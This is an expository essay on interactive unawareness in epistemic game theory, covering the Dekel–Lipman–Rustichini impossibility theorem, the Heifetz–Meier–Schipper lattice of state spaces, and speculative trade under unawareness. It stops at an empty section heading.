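# Interactive unawareness: the Heifetz–Meier–Schipper model and the Dekel–Lipman–Rustichini impossibility theorem

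## Watson and the silent dog: the impossibility theorem for standard state spaces

In epistemic game theory, the study of what players know and believe about the world and about one another, an agent is unaware of something when she has no conception of it. An agent who is only uncertain can list the possibilities but does not know which of them holds. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, calls uncertainty a lack of information and unawareness a lack of conception. Economists care about unawareness partly because it affects contracts. Someone who commissions a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants will not write a clause about it.

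In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that the usual models of knowledge allow only trivial kinds of unawareness. In 2006, Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper responded with a model that has many state spaces, arranged in a lattice from poorer to richer vocabularies.

### How the usual model represents knowledge

The usual model begins with a state space Ω, the set of all ways the world might be. Each member of Ω is a state, and any set of states is an event. For example, the event "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. A possibility correspondence P gives, for each state ω, the set P(ω) of states that the agent considers possible when ω is the true one. She knows an event E at ω if every state in P(ω) lies in E. The knowledge operator K maps E to the set of states where she knows E, so K(E) is itself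 an event and K can be applied to it again. If ¬E is the set of states in Ω outside E, then K¬K(E) is the event that she knows that she does not know E.

In most of economics, P is a partition, which divides Ω into cells that do not overlap, and the agent learns which cell contains the true state. She cannot tell the states in a cell apart, so if she does not know E at one of them, she does not know it at any of them, and she therefore knows that she does not know it. This property, ¬K(E) ⊆ K¬K(E), is called negative introspection. It conflicts with unawareness, since the man with the driveway does not know that the regulations will stop him and surely does not know that he does not know. Several economists therefore hoped to capture unawareness by keeping P without requiring it to be a partition.

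Two further properties still hold after that change. Necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, means that the agent always knows every tautology, because an event true at every state is Ω itself. Monotonicity means that if E implies F (E ⊆ F), then knowing E implies knowing F. Any K derived from a possibility correspondence P has both properties, whether or not P is a partition.

### What Watson is aware of

Dekel and colleagues adapt an example from the economist John Geanakoplos. If a man had intruded in the night, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had intruded, the cat would have howled. Neither animal made a sound. Sherlock Holmes infers from this that there was no intruder, but Watson does not draw any conclusion.

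Let a be the state in which a human intrudes, b the state in which a dog intrudes, and c the state with no intruder. In a and b, Watson learns from the noise what has happened, so P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {b}. In c, he infers nothing from the silence and considers all three states possible, so P(c) = {a, b, c}. These sets do not form a partition, because P(c) overlaps the other two.

The event {a} is that a man intruded. Watson knows this only at a, so K({a}) = {a} and ¬K({a}) = {b, c}. He knows that he does not know it only at b, the one state where P(ω) is contained in {b, c}. Hence K¬K({a}) = {b} and ¬K¬K({a}) = {a, c}. The only state in both {b, c} and {a, c} is c, where he neither knows that a man intruded nor knows that he does not know it. Further applications of ¬K alternate between these two sets. U(E) denotes the event that Watson is unaware of E. If unawareness means ignorance at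 every such level, then U({a}) = {c}.

The model gives an implausible result about whether Watson is aware of his own unawareness, which is the event {c}. He never knows {c}, so ¬K({c}) = Ω. He always knows Ω, so K¬K({c}) = Ω and ¬K¬K({c}) is empty. Therefore U({c}) = ∅. At c, Watson is unaware of a human intruder but aware of being unaware of one. A person might well suspect that he has overlooked something, but he can hardly have in mind the specific thing he has overlooked.

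### The axioms and the proof

A single bad example could result from a bad definition of U. Dekel and colleagues therefore allow any operator U that meets three conditions, rather than defining U from K.

Plausibility requires that U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E): an agent unaware of E does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. The reason is close to the meaning of the word. A doctor who practised decades before AIDS appeared did not foresee such a disease, so she had no opinion about her own ignorance of it. (Had someone asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she did not know, but the question would have ended her unawareness.)

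KU introspection requires that KU(E) = ∅, which means the agent never knows that she is unaware of a particular event E. If she knew this, it should be true, so she would be unaware of E. But knowing it should also bring E to mind, which would make her aware of E, and she cannot be both aware and unaware of E in the same state.

AU introspection, which Watson violates, requires that U(E) ⊆ UU(E), meaning that an agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. Equivalently, an agent who can contemplate being unaware of E has already thought of E.

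The proof of Theorem 1 takes three steps:

- U(E) ⊆ UU(E), by AU introspection.
- UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E) instead of E.
- ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω), because KU introspection makes KU(E) empty and so makes ¬KU(E) the whole of Ω.

At any state where the agent is unaware of some event, she therefore does not know Ω. Under necessitation, she knows Ω at every state, so U(E) = ∅ for every E and she is aware of everything. Under monotonicity, knowing any event F would imply knowing Ω, since F ⊆ Ω, so an agent who does not know Ω knows no event. Each result needs only one of the two properties, and knowledge defined by a possibility correspondence satisfies both.

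Giving up both does allow an agent to be unaware of some events and still know others. Dekel and colleagues change Watson's operator so that K(Ω) = {a, b} and K({a, c}) = {a, c}, and leave the rest of K alone. They set U({c}) = U({a, b}) = {c} and U(E) = ∅ for every other event E. All three axioms hold, and at c the agent is unaware of {c} and {a, b} but knows {a, c}.

In the repaired example, the agent is aware of Ω at c, because U(Ω) = ∅, yet she does not know it. This is odd, because someone who can think about rain should at least know that if it rains, it rains. Weak necessitation says that an agent knows the tautologies about whatever she is aware of, or in symbols ¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω). The example violates this condition, and Theorem 2 shows that no other repair can satisfy it while leaving the agent aware of some events and unaware of others at the same state. The three axioms already imply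 U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), and the contrapositive of weak necessitation is ¬K(Ω) ⊆ U(F) for every F. So U(E) ⊆ U(F) for any two events, which makes all the sets U(E) equal. At each state, the agent is therefore either aware of every event or unaware of every event, and in the second case plausibility implies that she knows nothing.

### Two assumptions behind the model

To find the source of the problem, Dekel and colleagues ask what one must assume to replace propositions with events, and they find two assumptions. The first, real states, is that every proposition is either true or false at every state, and tautologies are true at all of them. The second, event sufficiency, is that whether an agent knows or is aware of a proposition depends only on the set of states where it is true.

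The last step of the proof uses both assumptions. By real states, if "she knows that she is unaware of E" holds nowhere, then "she does not know that she is unaware of E" holds everywhere. By event sufficiency, the second sentence is then the same object of knowledge as "it rains or it does not rain". An agent who knows this tautology therefore counts as knowing a fact about her own unawareness of E.

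Of the two assumptions, Dekel and colleagues would rather drop real states. In the usual model, the same states describe the world for both the analyst and the agent, but an unaware agent's descriptions should be less complete. The paper's appendix has a small model that separates the two, with one real state, a, and one subjective state, b, which is how the world looks to the agent when a is true. A proposition is a pair (E, F), where E is the set of states where it is true and F is the set where it is false. If b is in neither set, the proposition is absent from the agent's description of the world, so she is unaware of it.

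The earlier proof fails in this model. When the agent is unaware of a proposition, the claim that she knows she is unaware of it is false at a and neither true nor false at b, where the question does not arise. "She does not know that she is unaware" is therefore true only at a. Since it is no longer a tautology, she can fail to know it while knowing every proposition that is true at both states. Analogues of the three axioms, necessitation and monotonicity all hold together. The model was meant to show where the impossibility result stops applying, and its inventors did not claim it would be useful. The 2006 lattice also drops the assumption that every proposition is either true or false at every state.

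### How far the theorem reaches

Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had reached a similar impasse in 1994, which they restate in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (1999). They defined an agent as unaware of an event E when she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. They also assumed symmetry, meaning that she is aware of E exactly when she is aware of ¬E. Together with standard assumptions (what she knows is true, she knows that she knows it, and she draws the logical consequences), symmetry implies negative introspection and therefore full awareness.

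*AU Introspection and Symmetry under non-trivial unawareness* (Tada, 2024) includes a derivation that shows the connection to the later theorem. Let A(E) = ¬U(E) denote awareness of E. Under those assumptions, being aware of one's awareness of E is the same as being aware of E, so U(E) = UA(E). By symmetry, UA(E) = UU(E). Therefore U(E) = UU(E), which gives AU introspection, and the 1998 proof then proceeds as before.

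The Watson example suggests that symmetry is not the source of the problem. At c, Watson does not know {a, b}, the event that there was an intruder, and does not know that he does not know it, so he is unaware of it on the two-level definition. On the same definition he is aware of the complement {c}, so the model fails symmetry. But he does know that he does not know that he does not know {a, b}, since K¬K¬K({a, b}) = Ω. If unawareness means ignorance at every level, he is therefore aware of {a, b} as well, and his unawareness is symmetric, yet the model still fails AU introspection. The 1998 proof explains the problem better because it does not use symmetry.

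Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, blames the impossibility result on necessitation, claiming that non-trivial unawareness always violates it and that it therefore cannot be used in arguments about an unaware agent. The Watson model is a counterexample, because necessitation holds there (K(Ω) = Ω) and unawareness is non-trivial (U({a}) = {c}). Rathke shows that negative introspection implies necessitation, observes that unawareness violates negative introspection, and concludes that necessitation must fail too. This does not follow, because necessitation holds even without negative introspection, as long as P(ω) is a subset of Ω, which it always is. Rathke (2024) in effect concedes this in a footnote to *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*.

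The later paper changes the definition of knowledge instead. At a state of unawareness the agent considers no state possible, so P(ω) = ∅, and she knows E only if her possibility set is nonempty and lies inside E. Necessitation now fails, as intended, but monotonicity still holds, and half of Theorem 1 needs only that property. In Rathke's example, P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = ∅ and P(d) = Ω. At c the agent knows nothing and is unaware of every event, which is the triviality the theorem predicts. At d she is unaware of {a} but not unaware of that unawareness, which is Watson's predicament again. Tada's own example without necessitation also satisfies monotonicity, and its unaware agent knows nothing either.

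Fritz and Lederman (2015) raise a more serious challenge in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. They accept the proof but deny that it shows that standard state-space models preclude unawareness, as the title of the 1998 paper claims. The proof needs the axioms to hold at every state. But the arguments for the axioms concern agents in the situations that the model is meant to describe, and some states may be in the model only to specify what the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues already allow the laws of logic to fail at subjective states, so it is unclear why their axioms about awareness should have to hold there.

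Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which the axioms hold at the one real state, necessitation holds everywhere, and the agent is unaware of something. Their construction carries over to Watson if we keep his P, treat c as the only real state, and count him as unaware of {a} and {a, c}, and nothing else, at a and c. All three axioms then hold at c but not at a, where he knows {a} despite being counted as unaware of it, and also knows that he is unaware of it. So KU({a}) is {a} instead of ∅, ¬KU({a}) is not all of Ω, and the third step of the proof fails.

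The objection succeeds, but state a then no longer represents what it was supposed to, a night on which the dog barks and Watson understands why. Anyone who wants the model to cover that night must impose the axioms there, and if all the states are real, the theorem applies in full. Fritz and Lederman would reply that a merely subjective state need not depict anything. They also argue that such states are unavoidable. By AU introspection and plausibility, an agent unaware of E does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. In these models, an agent fails to know something only if she considers possible a state where it is false. So she must consider possible a state at which she does know that she is unaware of E, and KU introspection fails there.

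Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, challenges the second step. The proof uses only the half of plausibility that says an unaware agent does not know that she does not know. Suppose that nobody can know some event F. Then ¬K(F) is Ω, and since everyone knows Ω, plausibility implies that everyone is aware of F, which seems a strange way to become aware of something. Holliday would waive this half of the axiom for events that are impossible to know, and shows that non-trivial unawareness is then consistent with the other axioms. By KU introspection, U(E) is such an event, so the waiver removes the step that the proof needs. The waiver is attractive if awareness relates agents to sets of states, but much less so if it relates them to sentences, because nobody can know the sentence "I do not know F" without having F in mind.

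The meaning of "aware" also matters in Watson's case, because he knows what a barking dog is. In Conan Doyle's story, Inspector Gregory, rather than Watson, misses the clue, and Fritz and Lederman describe his lapse as a failure of attention. They distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. They hold that standard state spaces can model attending and conceiving, but perhaps not processing.

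Suppose that, at a single real state, awareness is symmetric, meaning that an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its complement. Suppose also that being aware of "E and F" implies being aware of E and of F. An agent aware of any event E is then aware of Ω, since E = E ∩ Ω. By symmetry, she is also aware of the empty event ∅. Since ∅ = ∅ ∩ F for any event F, she is aware of every event. This result is harder to avoid than the 1998 theorem because it needs no axioms at subjective states.

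Fritz and Lederman escape the impossibility result by rejecting the principle about conjunctions when awareness means attending or conceiving. Neither "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" nor "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" is true at any state, so in a standard model they are the same event. An agent can conceive of that event through sheep without having the concept of a black hole. This may reveal something about awareness, or it may be a symptom of describing thoughts too coarsely. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper keep both symmetry and the principle about conjunctions, so they cannot work with a single standard state space.

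## Two facts and four state spaces: how the lattice model avoids the theorem

In *Interactive Unawareness* (2006), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper model an agent who has no conception of something as reasoning in a space whose states leave it out. A 2004 draft of the paper has an example with one agent and two facts, p and q. Let p be the fact that city regulations forbid a driveway, and q the fact that the ground is firm enough for one. Someone who commissions a house may know q without ever having thought of p.

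### Spaces, events and negation

The richest space, S{p,q}, has four states, one for each combination of truth values of p and q. S{p} has only the states (p) and (¬p), S{q} has only (q) and (¬q), and S∅ has a single state that describes nothing. A projection takes each state to its description in a poorer vocabulary, so (p, ¬q) projects to (p) in S{p} and to (¬q) in S{q}. The spaces form a lattice, so any group of them has a least space above them all and a greatest space below them all. For S{p} and S{q}, these are S{p,q} and S∅.

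An event consists of a base, which is a set of states in one space, and all the extensions of those states to richer spaces, so not every set of states is an event. The event that p is true, [p], has the base (p) and the extensions (p, q) and (p, ¬q). Its base space is S{p}, the least expressive space in which p can be expressed.

To negate an event, one takes the complement of its base within the base space and adds that complement's extensions. ¬[p] therefore contains (¬p), (¬p, q) and (¬p, ¬q). The states (q), (¬q) and the single state of S∅ belong neither to [p] nor to ¬[p], because p is not in their vocabulary.

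Adding a third fact r gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states in eight spaces, because each fact can be true, false or missing from a state's vocabulary. "r is true" holds at nine states and fails at nine. It is inexpressible at the remaining nine: one state in S∅, two in S{p}, two in S{q} and four in S{p,q}.

Tautologies and contradictions also depend on vocabulary. An upward arrow stands for a set of states plus all its extensions, so S{p}↑, the tautology "p or not p", contains every state whose vocabulary includes p. Its negation, ∅S{p}, contains no states, but it is a contradiction in the vocabulary of p and is distinct from the contradiction in the vocabulary of q. The negation of ∅S{p} is S{p}↑ again.

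### What the agent considers possible

A state must also describe the agent. For each fact in the vocabulary, she knows whether it is true, is aware of it but unsure, or is unaware of it. S{p,q} now has 4 × 9 = 36 states, S{p} and S{q} have six each, and S∅ still has one, which makes 49. The possibility correspondence P gives a set of states for each of them, and it must meet five conditions:

- *Confinement*: P(ω) lies within one space, no richer than the space of ω. All the possibilities she considers share one vocabulary.
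- *Generalized reflexivity*: ω lies in P(ω)↑. The projection of the true state to her vocabulary is among the states she considers possible, so her picture may be incomplete but is never false.
- *Stationarity*: if ω′ is in P(ω), then P(ω′) = P(ω). She would have the same information at every state she considers possible, so she knows what she knows.
- *Projections preserve ignorance*: if ω projects to ω′ in a poorer space, then P(ω)↑ ⊆ P(ω′)↑. Deleting facts from the description of a state does not give her knowledge or awareness that she lacked.
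- *Projections preserve knowledge*: if ω projects to ω′ in a space no richer than her own vocabulary at ω, then P(ω′) is the projection of P(ω) to that space. She keeps any knowledge that the poorer vocabulary can still express.

The draft lists a sixth condition, that projections preserve awareness, but it follows from confinement and the preservation of knowledge.

As before, K(E) is the set of states at which P(ω) lies inside E. (If there are no such states, K(E) is the contradiction in E's vocabulary.) The last two conditions make K(E) an event with the same base space as E, so we can apply K to it again. If the agent knows E at some state, preservation of knowledge implies that she knows it at that state's projection to the base space S(E). If she knows E at a state in S(E), preservation of ignorance implies that she knows it at every extension of that state.

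Heifetz, Meier and Schipper define unawareness as Modica and Rustichini did in 1994: U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). Let ω be the state where p and q are true, the agent knows q, and she is unaware of p. At ω, the only state she considers possible is ν in S{q}, where q is true and she knows it. She knows q at ω because ν is in [q], but she does not know p, since ν is not in [p]. So ω is in ¬K[p]. But ν is not in ¬K[p], because that event has base space S{p} and contains no states of S{q}. At ω she therefore does not know that she does not know p, so ω is also in ¬K¬K[p], and hence in U[p].

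The six states of S{p} show how this works in every case:

| State in S{p} | States she considers possible | K[p] | ¬K[p] | K¬K[p] | U[p] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p true, she knows it | that state | yes | no | no | no |
| p false, she knows it | that state | no | yes | yes | no |
| p true, she is unsure | both "unsure" states | no | yes | yes | no |
| p false, she is unsure | both "unsure" states | no | yes | yes | no |
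| p true, she is unaware of p | the state of S∅ | no | yes | no | yes |
| p false, she is unaware of p | the state of S∅ | no | yes | no | yes |

ω projects to the fifth row. Preservation of ignorance explains why she is still unaware of p there. If her possibility set in that row were in S{p}, all its extensions would have a word for p. But P(ω)↑ must lie among those extensions, and it contains ν, which has no such word.

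Heifetz and colleagues prove that in the lattice, unlike in the Watson example, ignorance at two levels guarantees ignorance at every level. The two definitions of unawareness therefore coincide.

### The 1998 proof inside the lattice

The first two steps of the earlier proof still give U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E). The third step gives a different result because KU(E) is now the contradiction in E's vocabulary, so its negation is the tautology in that vocabulary. The chain therefore ends at U(E) ⊆ ¬K(S(E)↑) instead of U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).

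An agent who is unaware of p does not know "p or not p", which is the event S{p}↑. By monotonicity, she also does not know any event that implies S{p}↑, that is, any event whose description needs a word for p. But [q] does not imply S{p}↑, because [q] contains ν and S{p}↑ does not. She can therefore know q at ω.

The original necessitation property also holds, since K(Σ) = Σ, where Σ is the union of all the spaces. But Σ is only the tautology in the empty vocabulary, and knowing it requires no concepts. For richer vocabularies, the model satisfies weak necessitation as an equality, A(E) = K(S(E)↑), so an agent is aware of an event exactly when she knows the tautology in its vocabulary.

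Dekel and colleagues' second theorem, that an agent is aware of all events or none, therefore still holds within each vocabulary, that is, among events with the same base space. An agent who is aware of p is also aware of ¬p, of her own knowledge of p, and of everything else expressible in the same vocabulary.

The three axioms, weak necessitation and monotonicity all hold, and the assumption of real states fails, since p is neither true nor false at ν. Holliday, however, holds that the model violates KU introspection. His general version of the theorem has only one impossible event, and the axiom requires KU(E) to be that event, whereas in the lattice KU(E) is one of many contradictions. He also reports a reply that the model preserves the axiom's spirit. He is formally right, but no state belongs to KU(E), and the original argument for the axiom, that nobody can know she is unaware of a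 particular thing, supports only this conclusion.

The extra states would not help without the new rules about events. Suppose an analyst merges the 49 states into one ordinary space, keeps P, and defines the negation of an event as every state outside it. P(ω) is still {ν}, but ν now belongs to ¬K[p] because it is outside K[p]. At ω, the agent therefore knows that she does not know p, so she is no longer unaware of p.

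The same happens for every event E and every state ω. If P(ω) is not contained in E, then by stationarity P(ω′) is not contained in E for any ω′ she considers possible, so she knows that she does not know E. Negative introspection always holds, so she is aware of every event.

The merged model also makes her deluded. Since ν lies outside [p], she "knows" at ω that p is false, although p is true there. Heifetz and colleagues point out that such delusion can have economic effects of its own, which an analyst could mistake for effects of unawareness.

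### Why several agents need more spaces

Modica and Rustichini's 1999 paper already had an objective space with the full vocabulary and subjective spaces below it, but for only one agent. In the two-fact example, their model would omit the last two rows of the table and the corresponding two states of S{q}. The agent never considers these states possible, since she cannot have the thought that she is unaware of p in particular. The model would also omit the projections from S{p} and S{q} to S∅.

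With a second agent, both are necessary. Suppose Ann is aware of p but not of q, and thinks that Bob has never thought of p. The states she considers possible are in S{p}, and at those states Bob is unaware of p, so his possibility set there must be in S∅. The model must therefore contain states to represent Bob's unawareness as Ann imagines it, even if Bob is in fact aware of p.

Li (2008), in *Information Structures with Unawareness*, independently developed a different model. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, and a full state answers all of them. At each state, the agent receives the set of questions she is aware of and a set of full states that represents her factual information. She reasons in a space whose states answer only the questions she is aware of, and she sees the facts only as they project to that space.

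Li applies this to Watson. The dog's silence gives him the information that there was no intruder, but the question of an intruder has not occurred to him, so this information has no content in his subjective space. If someone asks him whether there was an intruder, he knows the answer at once.

Heifetz and colleagues criticise a 2003 extension of Li's model to several people because it requires anyone who is certain of the answers to all her own questions to know which questions everyone else has thought of. The lattice model allows Ann to know for certain that the regulations forbid the driveway and still wonder whether Bob has thought of them.

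### Logical foundations

A model can satisfy a list of axioms and still leave out situations that the axioms allow. To rule this out, *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2005, published 2008) builds the spaces from sentences. Each set of basic propositions generates a language that also includes sentences about what people know. A state in the corresponding space is a maximally consistent set of sentences, meaning that it implies no contradiction and contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. Projecting a state to a space with a poorer language deletes the sentences that language lacks.

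The axioms include the usual assumptions that people know only true things and know what they know. Three more make awareness depend only on the basic propositions in a sentence, so someone is aware of "p and q" exactly when she is aware of p and of q. The standard rule that people know the consequences of what they know applies here only when the consequence contains no new basic propositions. The builder's client can infer "the ground is firm or it is not raining" from "the ground is firm" only if rain is already in her vocabulary.

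Heifetz and colleagues prove that these states form an unawareness structure, and that knowledge of events in it matches the sentences about knowledge in each state. The axioms are therefore sound and complete for unawareness structures, meaning that a sentence follows from them exactly when it is true wherever it can be expressed. In parallel work, Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo gave the same structures a complete logic with three truth values, the third for sentences that a state's vocabulary cannot express.

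In the lattice, the correspondence P represents both what the agent cannot rule out and what she cannot conceive of. *Awareness Logic* (Belardinelli and Rendsvig, 2020) separates the two. It starts with a single Kripke model, a set of worlds with links between those that an agent cannot tell apart, and makes a copy of it for every subset of the basic propositions. The links represent uncertainty, and a separate map represents unawareness by taking each world to its copy in the agent's own vocabulary.

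If that map meets three conditions and the links divide the worlds into cells, this Kripke model satisfies the same sentences about knowledge and awareness as the original lattice. Its links between the full worlds also determine whether the agent at ω could tell p from ¬p if p occurred to her, which the lattice leaves undetermined.

Logicians call such information implicit knowledge. Belardinelli and Schipper (2024), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, define it within the lattice so that it agrees with what the agent explicitly knows. They also prove that the lattice is equivalent to a class of the models Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1988, in which each agent has a list of the sentences she is aware of.

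The paper opens with an imaginary dinner at which an economist doubts the notion of implicit knowledge. Testing whether someone implicitly knows p requires mentioning p, which makes her knowledge explicit. It is also unclear whether a person who has just become aware of p would have exactly the information the analyst had attributed to her. The notion seems harmless for Watson, because he has already noticed that the dog was silent. It is harder to say what the client implicitly knows about regulations she has never looked up.

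### False beliefs and empty events

Holliday rejects the definition of awareness in terms of knowledge. Suppose an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is hiding its losses through fraud. He does not know that it is profitable, because it is not. Since he believes he knows it, he also does not know that he does not know it. He is therefore unaware of the firm's profitability on the two-level definition, even though he thinks about it constantly.

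This is a good objection to the definition but a weaker one to the lattice. Generalized reflexivity rules out false beliefs in the 2006 model, so the model excludes the investor. Belardinelli and Schipper defend such strong assumptions about knowledge by arguing that they separate the effects of unawareness from those of mistakes in reasoning.

A model that allows false beliefs can also define awareness differently. Belardinelli and Rendsvig restate the 2006 model so that an agent is aware of an event when every state she considers possible is described in a vocabulary that can express it. In the original model, this is equivalent to the two-level definition. Without generalized reflexivity, it correctly counts the investor as aware of profit, because the investor considers only states where the firm is profitable, and the vocabulary of those states includes profit.

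Holliday's own model has a single space of partial descriptions, ordered from coarse to fine, and a separate correspondence for awareness. He shows that awareness cannot be defined from knowledge and belief in this model. Two agents may both know and believe nothing beyond the trivial event, yet one is aware of everything and the other is not. In the lattice model, these agents would differ in knowledge, because only the first would know "p or not p".

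The lattice has this advantage because it distinguishes between tautologies. Holliday objects that its events do not obey the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not". For instance, [p] does not imply "p or q", because q cannot be expressed at the state (p) in S{p}. He suggests that the lattice's events are combinations of a truth condition and a subject matter rather than events in the usual sense. That seems a fair description, and combining the two may be a merit when modelling what a person can think about.

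Rathke (2025), in *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces*, objects to the model's many contradictions on set-theoretic grounds. Two sets with the same members are identical, so there is only one empty set, and ∅S{p} cannot differ from ∅S{q}. This would be correct if each contradiction were just a set, but Heifetz and colleagues define an event as a pair, consisting of a set of states and a base space, in both the canonical-model paper and a 2013 paper. The pairs (∅, S{p}) and (∅, S{q}) have different second members, so they are distinct under standard set theory. Li mentions the same device in a footnote.

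Rathke prefers a single empty set. Under his rules, the negation of any space's tautology is the event that contains every state, so "It is not the case that p or not p" would be true everywhere, and the step from KU(E) to the tautology in E's vocabulary would fail.

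## The sale of a firm: trade between parties who overlook different things

People trade speculatively when each hopes to profit only by judging an asset's value better than the other. Most currency trading is speculative, yet standard theory implies that rational people with the same prior beliefs should not trade this way. Heifetz and colleagues first applied the lattice model to this puzzle.

### The no-trade theorem and a first example

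Suppose that a buyer and a seller have a common prior, so both form their beliefs by updating the same probability distribution on what they have learned. Suppose also that it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade a firm at price x, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that both must then be indifferent to the trade.

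To see why, let E be the event that their willingness to trade at price x is common knowledge. E consists of whole cells of the buyer's partition. In each cell she expects the firm to be worth at least x, so its average value over E is at least x. The same argument for the seller shows that the average is at most x. Because they share a prior, the two averages are the same and equal x, so both expect exactly x in every cell of E that has positive probability.

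In the 2006 example, a firm is worth 100. An innovation that only the buyer has conceived of would add 10, and a lawsuit that only the seller has conceived of would cost 10. The buyer thinks the firm is worth 100 or 110 and gladly pays 100, while the seller thinks it is worth 100 or 90 and gladly accepts.

The buyer believes that the seller has never thought of the innovation, and she has never thought of a lawsuit herself. She therefore believes that he reasons in the poorest space, where the firm is worth 100 and he has no reason to refuse that price. He believes the same about her. Both are willing to trade at 100 in every state of every space, so their willingness is common knowledge, and in the richest space both strictly prefer to trade.

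This cannot happen in a standard model where whatever people know is true. If the buyer's willingness is common knowledge, the firm must be worth at least 100 at every relevant state, because she always considers the true state possible. The seller's willingness implies that the firm is worth at most 100, so neither can expect a gain.

### The sale at 90

The first example has no probabilities, so it does not show whether the two parties could share a prior. *Unawareness, Beliefs, and Speculative Trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2012) gives a version in which the parties do share one. The firm is worth 100 if sales are high and 80 if they are low. The innovation adds 20 and the lawsuit subtracts 20. The three facts combine into eight states, each with probability 1/8.

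A type mapping now replaces the possibility correspondence and meets similar conditions. For each state, it gives the agent a probability distribution over the states of one space. She is aware of an event if that space can express it.

A common prior consists of one distribution for each space, and each distribution is the marginal of those on richer spaces. The probability of a state in a poorer space is the total probability of the states in any one richer space that project to it. For example, "innovation and high sales" has two extensions, one with a lawsuit and one without, so its probability is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The prior must also be a weighted average of each agent's beliefs, taken over the states where the agent is aware of the event in question. Here neither party has private information, so each party's belief is the marginal on that party's own space.

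| Facts in the vocabulary | Who reasons this way | Possible values of the firm, all equally likely | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, innovation, lawsuit | nobody | 120, 100, 100, 100, 80, 80, 80, 60 | 90 |
| Sales, innovation | the buyer | 120, 100, 100, 80 | 100 |
| Sales, lawsuit | the seller | 100, 80, 80, 60 | 80 |
| Sales | each party, as the other imagines | 100, 80 | 90 |

The buyer and seller trade at 90. Each expects to gain 10 and is certain that the other expects to gain nothing. It is common certainty that both are willing to trade. Common certainty is like common knowledge, but with "knows" replaced by "assigns probability one".

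The buyer and the seller both give high sales a probability of 1/2, and sales are the only one of the three facts that both have in mind, so they do not disagree about any probability. The difference is in the firm's value. The buyer values the firm at 120 if there is an innovation and sales are high. That state has two extensions, one without a lawsuit, worth 120, and one with a lawsuit, worth 100, so the average is 110. The model allows this discrepancy because an asset's value at a state can differ from its value at the state's projection, as *Speculative Trade under Unawareness* (Meier and Schipper, 2014) points out.

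If every poorer state instead had the average value of its extensions, all four expected values in the table would be 90 and neither party would expect a gain. The example therefore assumes that people value a firm as if nothing they have overlooked will happen. This is plausible for a buyer who adds up the contingencies she can think of, but less so for one who relies on the sale prices of similar firms, which may already reflect lawsuits she has never considered.

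### What remains impossible

Some kinds of speculation remain impossible even with unawareness. A common prior is positive if it gives positive probability to every belief an agent might hold. Heifetz and colleagues prove that under such a prior, there is never common certainty of a strict preference to trade. For any numbers x₁ < x₂, it cannot be common certainty that the seller expects at most x₁ and the buyer at least x₂. In the sale at 90, the buyer is certain that the seller is indifferent, so she is not even certain that both strictly prefer to trade.

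The proof supposes that such common certainty holds at some state and derives a contradiction in three steps:

- Among the spaces that contain a state of this kind, choose a minimal one, so that no poorer space contains any.
- At these states, everyone is certain that the common certainty holds, so everyone's beliefs are concentrated on states of the same kind. Those beliefs cannot lie in a richer space, by confinement, or in a poorer one, by the choice of space. All the agents therefore reason in the chosen space.
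- These states form an ordinary model with a single space, and the prior conditional on them is a common prior for it. By the averaging argument above, the firm's average value is both at most x₁ and at least x₂, which is impossible.

The agreement theorem, which Robert Aumann proved for standard models in 1976, also carries over. If it is common certainty that one agent gives an event probability p and another gives it probability q, then p = q. An asset that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise illustrates the connection with trade.

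Meier and Schipper conclude that arbitrarily small transaction costs rule out speculation. Suppose each party must pay a fee of 1. The buyer is then willing to trade at 90 only if she expects the firm to be worth at least 91, and the seller only if he expects it to be worth at most 89. By the theorem, it cannot be common certainty that both conditions hold. The buyer now thinks that the seller will refuse, because he would receive 89 for a firm she believes he values at 90. Yet each still expects to gain 9, so both would say yes if a broker asked them separately, and the sale could still go ahead.

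In standard finite models, the converse also holds. If agents can never be commonly certain that they both want to take a bet, they have a common prior. Heifetz and colleagues show by example that this fails under unawareness. Suppose Ann is aware of p but unsure whether Bob is. Conditional on his being aware of it, she gives p probability 3/4, whereas Bob, when aware of it, gives it probability 1/2. No common prior fits both beliefs, but Ann and Bob can never be commonly certain that they both want to bet on p, because Ann always considers it possible that Bob is unaware of it.

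The no-trade theorem also depends on the conditions that relate a state to its projections. *Unawareness of Theorems* (Galanis 2013) weakens these conditions, so that someone who is unaware of a theorem may also reason badly about what others know. Two agents can then disagree about whether a third knows some event, and no-trade theorems fail.

Meier and Schipper extend the theorem to models with infinitely many states and spaces. This matters because people are more likely to overlook something when there is a lot to be aware of. The first step of the proof needs the extra assumption that the lattice is well-founded, meaning that every nonempty collection of spaces has a minimal member. Without it, the buyer might think that the seller is less aware than she is and that he thinks the same of her, and so on down the lattice without end, leaving no minimal space to choose.

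They also assume that the asset's value varies continuously from state to state. This still allows for government bonds whose value drops suddenly if the eurozone breaks up, because the states where the eurozone survives and those where it breaks up can form separate parts of a space.

### Overlooking a lawsuit and ruling it out

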